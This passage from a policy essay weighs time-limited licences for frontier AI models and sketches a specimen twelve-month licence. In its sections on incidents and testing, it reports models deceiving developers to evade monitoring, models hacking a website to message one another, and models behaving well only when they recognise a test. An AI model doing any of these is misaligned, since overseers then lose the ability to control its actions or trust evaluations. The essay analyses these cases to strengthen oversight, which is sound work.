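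A year of use will rarely produce the data this principle requires, though the principle itself is hard to fault. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, or dangerous, with a 10 percent chance. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability that it is dangerous falls only from 50 percent to about 47 percent. The regulator has learned almost nothing about whether the model is safe, even though the developer will present the year as a perfect safety record.

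#### Smaller incidents

A regulator could look at less serious events instead, since they happen more often. The bill lists some, including theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. An increase in the frequency of such incidents during the licence would be a good reason to refuse renewal.

A developer who looks harder for problems will find more of them, so a careless company could have a better record than a careful one. Developers may also withhold bad news. In May 2026 OpenAI's models broke into a German website and turned it into a message board for one another. By the time Reuters made this public on 4 September, OpenAI officials had known for weeks, according to Irwin. If a licence had come up for renewal in August, the regulator could easily have made its decision without knowing about the break-in. The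 regulator would need strict reporting deadlines and penalties for concealment, and it would have to judge a developer partly on how well it searches for problems.

#### Models that recognise tests

Testing a model does not require waiting for real incidents, but the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document released with it in November 2026, reported that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

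Renewal decisions could end up favouring models that are better at recognising tests. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in 2 percent of difficult tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, evaluators will see a failure rate of 0.4 percent. If a later version is no better behaved but recognises 95 percent of tests, they will see 0.1 percent. The developer will appear to have cut failures by three quarters, and a regulator who compares the two results will reward it for a model that has only improved at recognising tests.

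Real models are not this simple, and recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well. But the bias gets worse as models become more capable, so a regulator should be wary of any improvement that shows up only in tests. Ordinary use is harder for a model to mistake for a test, and a year with a restricted group produces records of it. This is an advantage of a limited licence over a single decision before release. Somebody still has to notice any misconduct in the records, which gets harder if the model can evade monitors.

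#### Why a low risk may not last

In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that as of July the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. (A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

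If a model is judged safe mostly because it lacks some abilities, that judgement stops applying once the model gains them, even if the licence has not expired. A developer can give the model those abilities during the licence term by providing better tools or more time to work on a problem. A licence based on such a judgement should therefore end, or at least return to the regulator for review, when the model passes a stated level of capability.

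METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If a licence renewal depended on the public record, the developer would largely control the evidence.

A more modest test would check whether the developer has met its obligations. A regulator can establish whether the developer reported incidents on time, stayed under the user cap and could switch the model off when asked, and whether its safeguards held when hired attackers spent a month on them. This test would catch careless developers and might persuade others to be more careful, but a well-run company with a dangerous model could pass it. Regulators should probably use it anyway, and be open that a renewal means the developer has behaved responsibly, which is weaker than a finding that the model is safe.

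### A specimen twelve-month licence

The following hypothetical licence combines terms that earlier cases give some reason to include. It covers one named model that runs on the developer's own systems. It could not cover an open-weight release, because nobody could enforce the end date on copies already downloaded.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator licenses the model for up to one million users, and the developer pays into a shutdown fund |
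| 1 to 8 | An independent reviewer examines usage records and incident reports, and hires people to attack the safeguards |
| 6 | The developer switches the model off for two days for a random sample of customers, leaving out safety-critical uses |
| 8 | The developer's evidence is due |
| 9 | The reviewer publishes its findings, except for details that would help attackers |
| 10 | The regulator renews the licence or refuses, with written reasons |
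| 10 to 12 | After a refusal, customers move to other models |
| 12 | The licence ends unless the regulator has renewed it |

#### The user cap

A cap prevents the kind of growth that made E-Verify hard to end, because it keeps the deployment small until someone has looked at the evidence. The licence should limit the total computing power used to serve the model as well as the number of accounts, because one business customer might run thousands of copies at once as automated workers.

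For a popular product, the cap is the most burdensome of these terms. Nearly all of Fable 5's hundreds of millions of users would have had to wait. A capped release can also miss rare harms, even with a million users, just as a small sandbox test can.

#### The evidence deadline

Sarepta missed the deadline for evidence on its drug Exondys 51 and kept selling it. Under the specimen licence, a developer that has not delivered its evidence by the end of month 8 cannot apply for renewal, so being late has the same result as failing. In return, the regulator gives up four months of data and will sometimes lose a good model because of a late study. It could reduce that risk by agreeing at the start exactly which data it needs, and by collecting usage records automatically instead of relying on the developer to report them.

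If the evidence arrives on time but is inconclusive, the licence would allow one further year under the same cap, with better measurement. When France extended its camera software trial in August 2026, it instead allowed the software in many more places.

#### The reviewer

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), claims about AI safety still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors that companies have chosen. The paper proposes a body to accredit and fund independent assessors. In the specimen, the regulator chooses the reviewer and pays it from a levy on all licensed developers. The July FRONTIER Act is looser. It bars a financial interest between a large developer and its annual auditor, but the developer still hires the auditor.

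Good reviewers are scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposal for tests before release, warned that the requirement would bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity", referring to the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. The institute added that, with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Outside review also creates a security risk, since every outsider with access to a model's internal records could leak or steal them.

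#### Expiry without a savings clause

The licence ends by default after month 12, so the model must stop if the regulator does nothing. This gives the developer a strong reason to supply evidence, but an overworked regulator could end a good model by failing to read that evidence. European drug law avoids this by keeping the old authorisation valid while a renewal is pending, but this means that a delay extends the permission. In the specimen, a developer that has met its deadlines can ask a court in month 10 to make the regulator decide within 30 days. The licence still ends after month 12 if the regulator has not decided.

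The licence has no savings clause because surveillance under Section 702 carried on after the law had lapsed. Ending everything on one day would be harsh without warning, so users have the last two months of the term to move. Some customers will ignore the refusal in the hope of a late reprieve, as some Pentagon staff did when told to give up Claude. The regulator would have to refuse a few reprieves before people believed the date was final.

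#### The shutdown fund

Federal agencies and their contractors were unprepared for the removal of Claude, so the licence would require the developer to keep a list of its business customers and the products that contain the model, keep an older approved model available, and pay into a fund that helps customers switch. Owners of American nuclear power plants similarly have to set aside money to dismantle them. At $50 a user, the fund for a million users would be $50 million. This would be a negligible expense for a large developer, but might be a noticeable one for a small developer.

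The two-day switch-off in month 6 is meant to measure the stopping cost. It will annoy customers. It may also underestimate the cost, because people can postpone their work for two days but not indefinitely, though the estimate would still be better than a lobbyist's.

#### Changes and successors

A developer could greatly change a licensed model within the year. The July FRONTIER Act's term for this is "substantial modification", which includes adding a new feature or releasing a model's parameters, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. In the specimen, the regulator would have to approve such a change before it reached any user.

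A bigger problem is that a company replacing its models every few months could hold one first-year licence after another and never face a renewal. If OpenAI had received this licence for GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, it would have released GPT-6 Astra in the third month and GPT-6.2 Astra before the sixth.

It would help if the cap covered all of a developer's first-year models together, so that releasing a new model did not allow the developer another million users. It would also help to require the developer to include the old model's record in its application for the new one, and to show that it had fixed any serious fault. This requirement would make the licence partly a judgement on the developer, which seems right because a developer's staff and methods change more slowly than its models. However, it could delay a safer model because of its predecessor's faults.

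### Investment and incumbents

A company that has to ask permission every year may find it harder to raise money. The specimen licence is probably less of a threat to spending on a single model than to spending on data centres. Companies often replace their models before a year is up, but data centres take years to pay for themselves and depend on a whole series of licences. Suppose an investor counts on five years of income, a developer has a 90 percent chance of keeping a licence at the end of each year, and a refusal ends the income for good. The expected income is then 4.1 years' worth instead of five. In practice the loss would be smaller, because the owner could rent the computers to somebody else.

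AI companies may face uncertainty even without time-limited licences. Axios described federal policy in June 2026 as a series of interventions in individual companies, without clear rules, which created major uncertainty. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, less than five months after the government lifted the order that shut off its newest models. Investors evidently tolerate considerable political risk in AI. They might even prefer a licence with a known expiry date and a published test for renewal, but not if they expect the government to back down whenever a company resists.

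Licensing also tends to favour established companies. If a licence costs $20 million in staff, tests and fees, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.4 percent of it on the licence, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by applying its heaviest duties only to the biggest companies. Under the July text, verification organisations assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte argues that tying coverage to large investments in AI lets smaller innovators spend their time on new technology.

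Thresholds like these protect newcomers, but a small company with a dangerous model would escape the assessment. The July text lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to build models that only the largest companies can build today, so a regulator is more likely to need to lower the thresholds than to raise them.

Large companies can also influence what the law requires. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were.

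### Political pressure at each renewal

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that approval before release gives the White House immense leverage. Officials who can hold up a company's revenue can demand concessions, which may start with safety and extend to what a model is allowed to say.

A short licence increases the government's leverage over a company, because the company has to come back every year. Officials who wanted to punish it could let the licence expire without issuing an order. The ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic shows that this danger is real. Legislators cannot know whether later regulators will be timid, in which case expiry by default helps, or vindictive, in which case it does harm.

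Written reasons, a published review and a fast appeal would make abuse harder to hide. American courts tend to demand clear standards and prompt review when a licence affects speech. Some of what AI models produce may count as speech, so a licensing law might need these protections to survive in court. A two-year licence would also reduce the pressure by halving the number of renewals the company faces, but it would give the model twice as long to become hard to remove.

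### Foreign competitors

Stratfor warned in June that limits on the release and export of American models could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals develop and sell competing ones. A licence for the American market need not give Chinese companies an advantage there, because the same rule can apply to any company that offers a hosted model in that market. But it would not restrict Chinese companies' sales in other countries. If an American company may serve only a million users while a Chinese one serves everybody, customers abroad will choose the Chinese model rather than wait a year for the American one.

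The regulator could leave foreign customers out of the cap. This would protect exports but weaken the trial, since someone abroad could use the model to attack an American hospital. The regulator could also require the licence only for models above a high level of capability. A cap would then matter commercially only when the American model was well ahead, when a delay of some months would be less likely to make the company lose its lead. This works only while the lead lasts, and companies would argue about its size at every renewal.

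A user cap limits sales much more than research. A developer can keep improving its models while the public waits for access, so the country need not fall behind technically. For the same reason, the cap does little to reduce any danger that comes from developing the models rather than from customers using them.

### Models used only inside companies

The July FRONTIER Act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A licence that used this definition would apply only to release, although developers' safety frameworks must cover how they decide whether to use a model themselves. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in a letter that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The groups asked for independent evaluation before models go into use "both internally and externally".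 The SAFE AI Act would require tests before internal use and would let the regulator limit how far a company automates its own research.

A release licence could even make this problem worse. If a company faces caps, reviewers and deadlines when it releases a model but none when it uses the model internally, it has more reason to keep its best models to itself and use them to develop the next generation.

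The specimen licence could cover internal use if several of its terms changed. A cap on users would do little to limit use when a few researchers can direct thousands of copies, so the licence would have to limit computing power and what the model may do without a person's approval. Reviewers would need to work inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, because outsiders cannot see whether a model is still running. Customers would lose nothing in a shutdown, but the company's engineers might be as reluctant to give up a useful model as the Pentagon's analysts were.

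Twelve months would also be too long. Hashim and colleagues reported in November 2026 that some people expected AI to be able to train a more powerful successor on its own by the following summer. If they were right, a model with a one-year internal licence could produce its replacement before anyone reviewed it, and ending the licence would not undo that. For internal use, it would make more sense to tie the licence to an event than to a date, with a company needing a new licence before training any model that the licensed model had helped to design.
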